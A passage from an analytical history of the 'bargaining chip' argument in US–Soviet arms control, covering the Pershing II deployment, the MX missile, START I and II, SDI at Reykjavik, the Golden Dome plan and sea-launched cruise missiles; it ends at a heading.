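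NATO's deployment was probably necessary for a treaty this favorable to the alliance, though it would probably have failed to produce one under Gorbachev's predecessors. Gorbachev might have scrapped the SS-20s even if NATO had held back, since he did make some cuts without a deal. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that in 1988 he began to reduce the Soviet armed forces although the United States did not do the same. But giving up the Oka missile had already caused his first serious break with the military, and destroying hundreds of SS-20s would have been much harder to justify if there had been no Pershing IIs to remove.

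### What the deadline and the allies added

The deadline did not work as planned. It gave Moscow four years to see whether NATO would divide, and the treaty came four years after the deadline had passed. But deployment on schedule ended the Soviet hope of getting rid of the American missiles without making concessions. In Kydd's terms, the contest revealed which side could keep going. The Soviet Union already knew that the United States could afford 572 missiles, but was much less certain that West European governments could accept them and survive the next election.

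Making the deployment conditional helped those governments survive, because they could tell voters that Moscow could prevent it by removing its own missiles. A plan to deploy without an offer of talks would have been harder to defend, and West Germany might have refused it. The policy still came close to breaking up the alliance, as Moscow hoped it would. The historian Susan Colbourn subtitled her 2022 book *Euromissiles* "The Nuclear Weapons That Nearly Destroyed NATO".

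Reagan's public offer of zero also made it hard for the United States to keep the missiles once Gorbachev accepted, though some officials wanted to. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, wanted to keep missiles without nuclear warheads, but Reagan overruled him. In June 1987 the Pentagon proposed converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles and giving them to West Germany. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had doubts about eliminating the shorter-range missiles at all. These objections were reasonable if NATO needed new missiles whatever Moscow did, as it had claimed in 1979. If the United States had not publicly stated its terms, the objectors could more easily have asked for another concession or decided that the missiles had become indispensable.

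Relying on allies also meant that Washington could not complete the trade alone. West Germany owned older Pershing IA missiles, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. The Soviets wanted them eliminated, but the Americans refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. The dispute held up the treaty until Reagan privately appealed to Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor. On 26 August 1987, Kohl announced that West Germany would eliminate its Pershings once the American and Soviet missiles were gone.

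## The MX missile and the argument from talks in progress

In March 1985, days before new talks opened in Geneva, Reagan asked Congress to keep paying for another missile, the MX. *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* (White House, 1985) argued from the Pershing II case that the Soviets had returned to the talks only when they saw that they could not break NATO's resolve, and that Congress now had to show the same resolve. If Congress ended the MX program so early in the negotiations, the report argued, Moscow would have "every incentive not to negotiate seriously" and would wait for the United States to give up more.

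In this version of the bargaining-chip argument, a legislature should not cut a weapon during arms talks. The argument can protect almost any weapon, since even a poor one may look like a test of will once talks have begun. It can also protect a weapon for years, because talks can be slow. The START talks on long-range weapons, for example, opened in 1982 and produced a treaty in 1991.

### Ten warheads and nowhere safe to put them

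The MX (Missile Experimental), which Reagan renamed the Peacekeeper, weighed nearly 100 tons and carried ten warheads accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos. Its supporters wanted it because the Soviet Union had deployed more than 600 large, accurate SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) judged that the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos with only part of their force, and that the United States could not do the same to them.

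An MX in a silo would be vulnerable to a Soviet strike, and its ten warheads would make it a tempting target. The Pentagon therefore spent years looking for a way to hide, move or protect it.

President Carter planned to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The Soviets would have had to attack every shelter, which would have used up most of their roughly 5,000 ICBM warheads even at one warhead each. People in both states objected to the effect on their land and communities. Arms control advocates added that hiding missiles would make a future treaty harder to verify, according to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START talks.

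Reagan dropped Carter's plan and in November 1982 proposed placing 100 missiles in closely spaced silos. In theory, the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving behind them. Critics called the scheme "dunce pack" (Miller 1983, *Leaning on Scowcroft*). Some officials were already describing the MX as a bargaining chip, and NZPA's news report that month, *MX an N-bargaining chip?*, noted doubts about whether the administration meant to build the missile or trade it. On 7 December the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 against funding production.

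### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan asked a bipartisan commission to find a way forward. Its chairman was Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. In April the commission recommended three steps, which it said belonged together:

- The United States would put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos.
- It would develop a small missile with one warhead, later nicknamed Midgetman, for the early 1990s.
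- It would seek treaties that limited warheads instead of launchers, so that neither side gained by loading many warheads onto each missile.

The commission accepted that the silos were vulnerable but thought this mattered less than people had feared, because the Soviets would need different kinds of attack against silos and bomber bases and could not easily surprise both. Using old silos would also be cheaper, at $14.6 billion over five years compared with $22.9 billion for the closely spaced ones.

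The commission preferred single-warhead missiles but wanted to build one with ten warheads, partly for leverage. It argued that Moscow would not give up its large missiles if the United States abandoned the only new ICBM it could deploy that decade. It cited the ABM Treaty, which it said had come about "only because" the United States had a missile defense program. That claim was too strong, since Moscow had agreed to arms talks before Safeguard existed.

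Miller, who worked at Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, called the leverage argument plausible and impossible to disprove. But he doubted that the MX was the only American weapon that could bring the Soviets to an agreement. The Trident II submarine missile, due in the late 1980s, would threaten the same hardened targets and would be much harder to attack. He also doubted that 100 MXs would impress a country with more than 600 missiles of that size or larger. The commission had itself stressed that 100 were too few to attack all the Soviet ICBMs, to show that the MX would not threaten stability, but that limit also reduced the pressure the force could put on Moscow.

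Soviet planners did have reason to worry about the MX. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, only about 300 of their ICBMs would have survived an American first strike in 1979, and that number was likely to fall as the MX, Trident II and new cruise missiles arrived. The Soviets responded in part by pushing ahead with the SS-25, a mobile missile that would be harder to find. But the MX was only one of several threats, and Moscow could answer it without making a concession.

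### What Congress asked for in return

Reagan presented the MX as a remedy for unilateral restraint. On 16 May 1983 he said that America's "self-imposed restraint" had left the Soviet Union with "far less incentive" to negotiate, according to the Reagan Library (1983). He argued for the missile again that month in a Washington Post article, "The MX: A Key to Arms Reduction". Both houses then released money for engineering and flight tests. In the House, 91 Democrats and 148 Republicans voted yes.

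Many of these members wanted something in return for their votes. According to the State Department, three senators, William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy, had asked Reagan in April to revise the American position in START to follow the commission's advice, start work on the small missile, and propose a "build-down", under which each country would destroy two old warheads for every new one it deployed. In the House, Les Aspin, Norman Dicks and Albert Gore led a group of moderate Democrats who got Reagan to promise in writing that he would seriously pursue arms control. Aspin reasoned that once Reagan had the missile, Democrats could hold him responsible for getting an agreement.

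So the White House made the first concessions over the MX. They may have been small, since *Negotiating Primacy* describes the resulting changes in the START position as "mostly cosmetic". Senate support for the missile was conditional. The day after the Senate vote, 18 Republican senators told Reagan that it did not represent a consensus for deploying 100 missiles.

Some conservatives disliked the bargain for a different reason. Asman (1983), in *The Limits of Arm Control*, a Heritage Foundation paper, complained that linking the MX to American flexibility in the talks gave Moscow a veto over the weapon. The Soviets could refuse every offer, wait for Congress to blame Reagan, and see the missile cancelled without conceding anything. This worry was reasonable, but without conditions, members who had voted for the MX to get an agreement would have had no way to make the administration seek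 one.

### A price that officials did not expect Moscow to pay

In June 1983 Senator Claiborne Pell asked the administration when it would give up the MX. Kenneth Adelman, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that the United States would go ahead with the missile unless the Soviets reversed their build-up and gave up their heavy and medium ICBMs. The Soviets had 818 of these, according to press clippings in the Reagan Library's *MX Missiles* (1983). The American proposal in Geneva would have let them keep 210.

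Nunn concluded from the letter that the MX was "indeed a bargaining chip" and said "the only question is the price". Percy compared the offer to Reagan's zero option for missiles in Europe. But Cohen called the offer impractical, and a senior official said Soviet acceptance was "just not in the cards". Other officials said Adelman had worded the letter badly and had not meant all 818 missiles, though giving up the MX would still require deeper cuts than those proposed in Geneva. A White House official added that the letter was "not a signal" to Moscow and that the Soviets were unlikely to offer anything that would persuade the United States to drop the MX.

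An extreme demand doesn't prove that an offer is insincere. The zero option had looked just as unrealistic, and Moscow later accepted it. But Reagan stood by the zero option, whereas the White House began to back away from Adelman's terms almost as soon as they became public.

Reagan was vaguer in a radio address on 16 July. He said that the MX provided "leverage in Geneva" and that the United States could deploy fewer than 100 if the two sides agreed on deep reductions (Reagan Library, 1983). He cited the dissident Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who thought that talks on large missiles might become easier if the United States had the MX, even "only potentially". Reagan did not say how many missiles he would give up or what he wanted in return.

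The Soviet Union publicly rejected the idea. The Press reported that, after the Senate vote in May, a commentator for the Novosti news agency said Washington wanted the MX to "blackmail" Moscow and that building it would start a new round of the arms race. A government hoping to stop the missile would have said this whether or not the missile frightened it, so the statement is weak evidence either way.

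### The votes of March 1985 and the limit of 50

By early 1985 production of the first 21 missiles was under way, but Congress had withheld the next year's money until it voted again. That vote came in the month the Geneva talks opened. William Dickinson, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, argued in the Los Angeles Times that Reagan's modernization of American forces had brought the Soviets back to negotiations (Dickinson, *MX Will Give Us Strength in Arms-Control Talks*). The administration brought its chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, home from Geneva to speak to House members. Both houses voted to release the money, the House by 219 to 213.

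Legislators had reason to listen to Kampelman, who would have to bargain with whatever they gave him. But the talks were only two weeks old, so he could not yet have learned much about what concessions the MX would bring. A negotiator also has little reason to tell Congress that he can do without a weapon, because the money for it does not come out of his own budget.

Later that year Congress limited the number of MX missiles in silos to 50 until the administration found a basing scheme more likely to survive an attack. The White House had warned in its March report that a force smaller than 100 could look like "tokenism" and reflect badly on American resolve.

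The talks did not break down. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed cutting long-range weapons by half, and the eventual treaty halved the number of warheads on the SS-18s. This is good evidence that the second 50 missiles were unnecessary. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if Congress had cancelled the MX completely, because the first 50 went ahead and the Soviets still faced Trident II and the Strategic Defense Initiative.

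### What START I did and did not limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I on 31 July 1991. Under the treaty's counting rules, each could deploy up to 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on land-based and submarine missiles and no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18 heavy ICBMs with ten warheads each, or 3,080 warheads, so it had to give up half of them.

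Woolf found that START did not restrain the MX program. Its 50 missiles, carrying 500 warheads, fitted easily under the treaty's ceilings. The MX was also too small to count as a heavy missile under SALT II's definition, although people often called it one.

Cooper argues instead that the treaty closed the gap in ICBMs that had worried American planners, and that the United States therefore curtailed MX production and cancelled both Midgetman and a plan to put MX missiles on trains. The dates of these decisions help show how far he is right.

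| Date | Decision | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Limit of 50 MX missiles in silos | Congress |
| July 1991 | START I signed | Both governments |
| September 1991 | End of the plan to put the MX on trains | President George H. W. Bush |
| January 1992 | End of MX production and of Midgetman | Bush |
| January 1993 | START II signed, with all MX missiles to go | Both governments |

Congress had therefore limited the MX force to 50 missiles six years before START I, so the treaty did not cause the main reduction. Bush's order of January 1992 ended the little production that remained.

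Cooper has a better case on the trains and Midgetman, since Bush cancelled both within six months of signing the treaty. Reagan had proposed the trains in 1986 to meet Congress's demand for safer basing, and because the treaty would halve the number of SS-18 warheads, the United States had less need of either mobile missile. But the treaty allowed mobile ICBMs within limits, so it did not oblige Bush to cancel either program. Soviet hardliners had also failed to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and by the time Bush cancelled Midgetman, the Soviet Union no longer existed. Zwart, writing while Midgetman was still in development, had seen in it "a disturbing aura of deja vu" after the long dispute over the MX.

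Bush announced the September cancellation as part of a wider set of unilateral steps and did not ask for a treaty in return. Gorbachev replied in early October that the Soviet Union would build no more rail-based missiles and would keep its existing ones at their bases. Advocates of restraint had hoped for this kind of exchange, though by then the two governments were hardly behaving as rivals.

Cooper could still argue that the MX worked by putting pressure on Moscow, even if nobody traded it. Woolf replies that American defense spending rose by 34 percent between 1981 and 1986 without producing any progress in START during those years. She adds that new American weapons may have slowed the final years of the talks, because negotiators had to agree on how to count them. Neither point rules out pressure, which could take years to have an effect, but they make it hard to claim that the build-up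 brought a quick agreement.

*Negotiating Primacy* focuses more on the treaty's terms than on its causes, and considers those terms a success for Washington. In 1980 the Soviet Union had about 75 percent of its long-range warheads on ICBMs, compared with 24 percent for the United States. Rules that were strictest on large ICBMs therefore restricted Moscow far more, and the treaty left the most advanced American weapons relatively free. If the MX contributed to this result, it did so as part of a general position of strength, since the United States got the cut in SS-18s without giving up the missile it had supposedly built to trade for them.

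### START II and the trade that never happened

The MX became a bargaining chip with clear terms only in January 1992, when Bush offered in his State of the Union address to scrap all 50 missiles if the former Soviet republics eliminated every land-based missile with more than one warhead. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed START II along these lines on 3 January 1993, after less than a year of negotiation. It banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads and would have reduced each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads, with no more than 1,750 on submarines.

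The United States would give up the MX, and Russia would give up its SS-24s and all of its older SS-18s, which Washington had been trying to get rid of for 20 years. Woolf calls this an unambiguous case of negotiating from strength. Yeltsin knew Russia couldn't afford to maintain its aging Soviet forces even at the levels START I allowed. The Pentagon had also lost interest in the MX by then, because it had no acceptable way to make the missile mobile and was less afraid of a Russian first strike.

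The Scowcroft Commission was right in one sense, because the United States got a promise to eliminate the SS-18 in exchange for the MX. But the commission could not have foreseen in 1983 that the Soviet Union would collapse, and Russia's poverty explains its agreement to the trade better than the 50 American missiles do.

Many in Moscow disliked the START II terms that appealed to Washington. Russia depended heavily on its land-based missiles, and its officials soon complained that it could not afford the new single-warhead missiles needed to stay at the permitted level. NATO's expansion and its 1999 air war over Kosovo added to Russian resentment. The US Senate approved the treaty in January 1996, but the Russian parliament waited until April 2000 and tied its approval to the survival of the ABM Treaty. When the United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia withdrew from START II,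 which had never entered into force.

Missile defense would have given even a strong Russia a reason to keep its multiple warheads. Still, Woolf thinks that Russia accepted the terms because it was weak, and that frequent reminders of that weakness later pushed it to leave and rebuild its forces.

The U.S. Air Force began removing its MX missiles in October 2002, even though START II had collapsed four months earlier, and took the last one out of service in September 2005. Russia kept its SS-18s and developed another ten-warhead missile, the Sarmat, to replace them.

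## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the refusal to trade

Reagan's officials defended the MX missile as a bargaining chip, but Reagan said he would never trade the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders made limits on SDI a central demand at two summits. At the second, in Reykjavik in October 1986, they offered to cut long-range nuclear weapons by half if Reagan would accept those limits. Reagan refused, though bargaining chips are supposed to be traded for this kind of concession.

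Reagan announced the idea behind the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in a speech on 23 March 1983. He wanted scientists to find a way to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil, and much of the research was on lasers and other weapons that might work from space. The press called it "Star Wars". SDI was still a research program when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over it, and nobody knew whether it would lead to a working defense.

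### A chip or a lever

Reagan's advisers disagreed about what SDI was for. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser from 1983 to 1985, supported it more because he hoped a burst of American research would make Moscow take arms control seriously than because he expected it to work. Congress had recently rejected the plan to put MX missiles in closely spaced silos, and he worried that the United States had lost an important bargaining chip for the START talks.

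Paul Nitze, by then Shultz's adviser on arms control, was also willing to bargain. According to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of his biography, he accepted that a lasting treaty might require a smaller SDI, and he admitted this to Dobrynin in June 1985. That February he had proposed that any missile defense must work, survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the extra Soviet missiles needed to overcome it. Daniel Graham, a retired general who lobbied for missile defense, complained that these tests were meant to kill the program.

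Weinberger's aides at the Pentagon suspected Nitze of trying to trade SDI away. Philip Kunsberg, a lawyer Weinberger had hired to reread the ABM Treaty, concluded that it didn't ban developing and testing defenses based on new technologies such as lasers. In October 1985 Reagan decided that the United States was entitled to this "broad interpretation" but would keep to the traditional one for the time being. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to worry that an American promise to observe the treaty might not restrict SDI much.

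Some of the most detailed arguments against a trade came from outside the government. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) appeared shortly before Reagan's first summit with Gorbachev, when support for a trade was growing in Western Europe and the State Department. Gorbachev had just told visiting American senators that he would accept "radical reductions" in nuclear weapons if the United States abandoned SDI. The paper argued that no likely Soviet offer was good enough, because Moscow had about 9,500 long-range warheads and even half of them would leave the United States completely vulnerable.

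It also objected to each kind of limit that Moscow might want:

- **Research:** Much of the work took place in laboratories, where satellites couldn't see it, and companies would go on developing powerful lasers for commercial reasons.
- **Testing:** Without real tests, so many doubts would remain that Congress might refuse to pay for deployment.
- **Deployment:** The ABM Treaty already banned a national defense, and the paper accused Moscow of violating it.

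The paper called SDI a "lever" that could produce results at the talks while the United States kept the program. But a defense is more likely to stop a small attack than a large one, so Moscow would have helped SDI work by cutting its missiles while the program went ahead. A rival that expects to face a missile defense whatever it does therefore has good reason to keep its missiles.

Reagan thought he had an answer to this problem. He wanted both sides to eliminate their ballistic missiles before either deployed a defense, and he promised to share the technology. But he wanted a defense even in a world without nuclear missiles, in case someone built them again. This corresponds to the version of the earlier game in which the trade fails because country A would rather keep its weapon even after country B has disarmed.

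### Reykjavik, offer by offer

By the summer of 1986 both governments had proposed staying in the ABM Treaty for a fixed period, during which neither could deploy a national missile defense. The offers then changed quickly.

| Date in 1986 | Proposed by | Cuts in weapons | Limits on missile defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Soviet Union | Substantial cuts in long-range weapons | Both stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years and clarify what testing it allows |
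| 25 July | Reagan | Deep cuts at once, with the elimination of ballistic missiles to follow | Both stay in the treaty for about seven and a half years, then may deploy |
| 11 October | Gorbachev | Half of long-range weapons, and all intermediate-range missiles in Europe | Both stay in for at least ten years and test space weapons only in laboratories |
| 12 October | Reagan | Half of long-range weapons by the end of 1991 and all ballistic missiles by the end of 1996 | Both stay in for ten years, do whatever testing the treaty permits, then may deploy |
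| 12 October | Gorbachev | Half of long-range weapons by the end of 1991 and the rest by the end of 1996 | Both stay in for ten years, with space components tested only in laboratories |

Gorbachev's first offer at Reykjavik surprised the Americans. Shultz writes in *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, an extract from his memoirs, that Nitze called it the best Soviet proposal in 25 years. Nitze and Marshal Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, then negotiated through most of the night. They agreed on equal ceilings of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, close to the limits that START I set five years later. Gorbachev also agreed to halve the number of SS-18s.

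The leaders spent much of the final afternoon on SDI. While Reagan and Gorbachev were at lunch, Robert Linhard, an Air Force colonel on the White House staff, drafted the American offer to eliminate all ballistic missiles in ten years. Shultz presented it to Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, before Reagan had seen it. Reagan liked it because he had wanted to get rid of ballistic missiles all along.

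Gorbachev wanted to eliminate bombers as well, and the two leaders were soon talking about abolishing every nuclear weapon. In the Soviet record, published as *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, Reagan suggested that their negotiators could turn this into a treaty, and Gorbachev replied, "Well, all right." But Shultz told Reagan afterward that they had come nowhere near settling whether to eliminate all long-range weapons or only ballistic missiles.

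Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to include the word "laboratories." Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left it out deliberately, and Reagan said they had. Gorbachev feared that without it the United States would interpret the treaty to suit itself and test weapons in space while the Soviet Union was destroying its missiles. He said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted this. He also didn't believe the promise to share SDI, since the United States would not even share its equipment for drilling oil or processing milk.

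Reagan replied that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, and that his critics would say he had capitulated. He asked Gorbachev to drop the word as a personal favor. Gorbachev said he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but not this one. At one point Reagan passed Shultz a note asking, "Am I wrong?" Shultz whispered that Reagan was right.

Shultz valued SDI for its leverage, so he didn't want Reagan to give it up. He believed the program had produced the Soviet concessions, and that Moscow would have no reason to continue them if SDI died. This was a serious concern because the cuts would have taken ten years. But Linhard's draft had already dealt with a similar problem, since its limits on missile defense applied only as long as the reductions continued at an appropriate pace. The two sides could have attached the same condition to a limit on testing.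 Congress might still have lost interest in a program confined to laboratories, as the Heritage Foundation had warned, and then the threat to resume it would have been weak.

The trade would probably have done little immediate harm to SDI. Nitze found no persuasive evidence in 1987 that the United States could begin deploying a worthwhile system by 1994. A compromise may also have been possible, though nobody explored it. According to the Soviet transcript, Gorbachev asked in his last appeal for a ban on tests in space and didn't mention laboratories, which might have left room for tests on the ground. But he had switched almost interchangeably all afternoon between asking for a ban on space tests and asking to confine testing to laboratories, so he may not have meant to offer anything new.

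### Moscow drops the condition

Reagan's officials saw no reason to regret the refusal. In talking points written two days after the summit and quoted by the State Department, two National Security Council staff members called SDI "the necessary lever" for getting the Soviets to discuss deep reductions seriously, and credited it with bringing Moscow back to the talks.

Over the next three years, the Soviet Union gave up its demand for new limits on SDI. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That April, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, Soviet negotiators suggested a list of devices that neither side could put into space, with technical thresholds for what would count. The Americans saw this as a further concession, because it accepted some research outside laboratories. In return they offered briefings, data exchanges and visits to American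 facilities, but no new limits on testing.

Moscow largely stopped pressing the issue at the Washington summit in December 1987. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush that they should set aside their argument about weapons in space. Shevardnadze, who delivered the letter, said that START no longer depended on a new agreement about such weapons. The Soviet Union got no assurance that the United States would continue to observe the ABM Treaty. When START I was finished, it could only declare that it might leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

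The United States got large cuts in Soviet missiles without trading SDI. Moscow may have dropped its demand for that trade because it was less worried about SDI, though a believer in bargaining chips might conclude that Reagan had been right to hold out for better terms.

### Rival programs and cheap countermeasures

The best evidence on Soviet thinking comes from the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a defense industry official. Podvig used them in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) to reconstruct Moscow's response. He found little sign of alarm at first, despite the angry public statements. The commission that oversaw the Soviet defense industry held about 20 meetings in the third quarter of 1983, and none dealt with anything connected with Reagan's speech.

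The Soviet record weakens the claim that SDI brought Moscow back to negotiations. Soviet military and industrial planners did not specifically consider SDI's effects until about 1985, after the two governments had agreed to new talks. Moscow insisted on discussing space weapons, but it had sought limits on them before SDI, and it was the Americans who had to accept the subject. Soviet positions on missiles had also changed little since 1983.

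The Soviet defense industry was more enthusiastic about SDI than the political leaders were. It saw a chance to get money for its own projects, and in July 1985 the government approved two large collections of them. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, and SK-1000 covered weapons in space. The stated aim was to have the necessary technology by 1995 in case the Soviet Union decided to build a full missile defense. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and SK-1000 even included the Mir space station, probably because the industry thought the label would help with funding.

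Moscow began a matching response but soon lost interest. One of the most prominent projects was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites, which engineers had been working on since 1976. In 1985 the government ordered them to fly a mockup as early as 1986. By early 1987, after Reykjavik, officials worried that the flight would undermine their campaign against space weapons, and they removed the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. The rocket flew successfully on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on the spacecraft's successor had stopped by September.

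Soviet scientists had doubted the technology from early on. A commission led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype weapons using lasers or similar technologies were unlikely before about 2000. Specialists also knew of ways to defeat an American defense, but the leadership did not ask for a coordinated plan until after the Reykjavik summit. Two days after it ended, the Politburo told the military and the defense industry to speed up work on countermeasures, and they presented two programs in July 1987.

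The countermeasures were fairly simple, and Podvig found that most of the work on them used proven technology and was relatively inexpensive. A missile is easiest to detect while its engines are burning, and at that stage a defender can destroy all of its warheads with one hit. Soviet engineers studied engines that would burn for less time, heat-absorbing coatings, and missiles that would spin so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot. They also considered fitting the SS-18 with eight separate second stages, so that a defender would soon face eight targets instead of one. Other projects were meant to produce weapons against the satellites that an American defense would rely on.

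If he is right, SDI would probably have failed Nitze's third test, because Moscow could have overcome the defense for less than the United States would have spent to build it. The Soviets never deployed the missile countermeasures, which they intended to use only if arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. But the plans made their political leaders more confident that they could safely reduce their missiles.

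Some of the work outlasted the Soviet Union. In February 1987 designers began a missile called Albatros, whose warhead would glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defenses. The government cancelled the missile in 1989, but engineers flew the glider twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new American missile defense.

The Soviet defense industry also used the bargaining-chip argument. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end IS-MU, a ground-based anti-satellite weapon, because it thought giving up the weapon would strengthen the Soviet negotiating position. The industry replied that the country needed the weapon to attack American missile defense satellites or to use as leverage in the talks. The industry won, and IS-MU entered service in April 1991. Russia retired it in August 1993.

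### Concessions, delay or neither

Shultz makes the main case that SDI forced Soviet concessions. He saw Gorbachev offer one concession after another at Reykjavik and ask for limits on SDI in return. He suspected that the Soviets thought American scientists were further ahead than they really were. As with Safeguard, Moscow may have been reacting to what the program could become.

The timing is a problem for this view. Moscow accepted the INF Treaty and then dropped its condition for START after it had found ways to defeat an American defense. If fear of SDI had been the main cause of Soviet concessions, they should have slowed as the fear faded. Shultz's explanation is that Gorbachev could never really take back his offers once he had made them. That may be true of the Reykjavik offers, but it does not explain Moscow's later decision to stop demanding limits on SDI.

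Podvig argues that Gorbachev wanted to reduce nuclear weapons anyway, but that SDI was an obstacle because he could not agree to deep cuts while the United States might build a defense against the remaining missiles. On this reading, Moscow was asking Reagan to stop blocking cuts it already wanted, rather than offering those cuts as a concession to end SDI. In an earlier essay, Podvig (2013) called SDI "counterproductive as a bargaining chip".

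American negotiators could not easily have told whether SDI had made Gorbachev willing to cut Soviet forces or he already wanted to, since in either case Moscow would have offered large cuts in return for limits on SDI. The difference matters for the bargaining-chip argument because if Gorbachev already wanted the cuts, the United States might have got them sooner by never starting SDI. Podvig goes too far in writing that there is no sign Moscow ever considered trading its forces for limits on the program, since Gorbachev's remark to the senators in 1985 sounded very much like such an offer. But the documents support his view that Soviet leaders wanted reductions for their own reasons, including the burden of military spending.

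A third possibility is that SDI made little difference. It did not bankrupt the Soviet Union, though some of its admirers believe it did. The most expensive Soviet projects had begun before 1983, and most of the rest never got beyond research on paper. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that it had played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. A modest role is easier to defend than a decisive one. But SDI took up much of the leaders' time at two summits and was the immediate reason they left Reykjavik without an agreement, so it's hard to argue that it made little difference.

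The evidence best supports the view that SDI delayed agreement, though probably not by the full five years between Reykjavik and START I, because negotiators also had to settle how to count bombers and what to do about cruise missiles. The refusal to trade SDI did not clearly prevent the abolition of nuclear weapons, since the leaders had discussed abolition for only a few minutes and would have needed Britain, France and China to join. It more likely prevented an earlier treaty with roughly the limits that Nitze and Akhromeyev had agreed on overnight.

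SDI may still have given the United States some leverage in 1985 and 1986, while Moscow was unsure what the program could do. If so, Reagan could have gotten the most in exchange for limits on SDI at Reykjavik. Afterward the Soviets worked on countermeasures, and those limits became worth less to them.

### Golden Dome

The United States is again planning a large missile defense. President Trump ordered work on the system, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025. In a joint statement that May, Russia and China condemned it as a threat to strategic stability. Some American specialists also object, including Lamb and Grego (2026) in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*.

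Trump has also said that he wants a nuclear agreement with both Russia and China. Days before New START expired, he promised a better agreement. In November he met Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) predicted that any hope of a grand bargain would end in disappointment because the three governments had conflicting goals. Trump's officials spoke of reducing the number of nuclear weapons and preventing an unlimited arms race, but that is not an offer to limit Golden Dome.

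Golden Dome could be easier to trade than SDI if its goals are modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes a defense against rogue attacks and against strikes meant to kill the country's leaders. The United States could defend against rogue attacks with too few interceptors to stop a full Russian attack. Such a limit might reassure Moscow but not Beijing, because China has far fewer long-range missiles than Russia and would worry about a much smaller defense. Both would also want to know how quickly the United States could add interceptors.

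## Sea-launched cruise missiles and the problem of verification

Governments can count missile silos by satellite, but not the cruise missiles aboard a submarine. The sea-launched cruise missile (SLCM) is therefore the hardest case for the argument's fifth premise, that two governments can write down a trade in terms each can check. It also began more openly as a bargaining chip than most American weapons did.

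### A program meant to last a year

In June 1972, a few weeks after Nixon signed SALT I, Laird asked Congress for another $1.3 billion for strategic weapons. He described the money as both a hedge against a breakdown in relations with Moscow and a bargaining chip for later talks, according to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*. Most of it was for a new bomber and a new submarine missile, but $20 million was for a long-range nuclear cruise missile that submarines could fire at targets on land.

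SALT I did not limit cruise missiles. The Soviet Union already had short-range ones at sea and had apparently refused to discuss them. Huisken (1980) explains in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* that American officials concluded Moscow would have little reason to change its mind until the United States had similar weapons. He also thinks that neither Laird nor his research director had a convincing military reason for the missile.

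Some naval officers didn't expect the program to last. Engel's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* describes a phone call that June from a captain on the naval staff to Walter Locke, who later managed the program. The captain told Locke to "do the right thing" with the money, meaning to spend it on work the Navy could use afterward. Locke understood that the Pentagon planned to end the program after a year.

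Kissinger helped preserve the idea of a strategic cruise missile. On 11 June 1973, when the Pentagon was about to cancel a related Air Force missile, he wrote to William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, that a strategic cruise missile would be a useful bargaining chip in SALT. He repeated this in July, about a week after the cancellation. The Air Force project soon returned, renamed the air-launched cruise missile, and the Navy continued with its own.

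Clements later took more of the credit. In a 1977 interview, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010), he recalled telling Kissinger what the new technology could do, and said Kissinger had "approved my idea". Kissinger is often quoted as complaining afterward that he hadn't expected the Pentagon to fall in love with the missile. Sources word the remark differently, so his 1973 letters are better evidence of what he intended.

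The complaint also exaggerates how much the military liked the weapon. The Air Force preferred a new bomber, the Army refused to develop the ground-launched version, and the admirals in charge of aircraft carriers saw it as a competitor. Engel found that senior civilians had to intervene at every important stage.

The cruise missile's main supporters in the Navy were officers who wanted a long-range, conventionally armed missile for attacking ships. They let the nuclear version go first because it attracted money and worried the carrier admirals less. Funding for the nuclear version, the bargaining chip, therefore paid for much of the development of a conventional missile that they did not intend to trade.

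### The trade that Washington turned down

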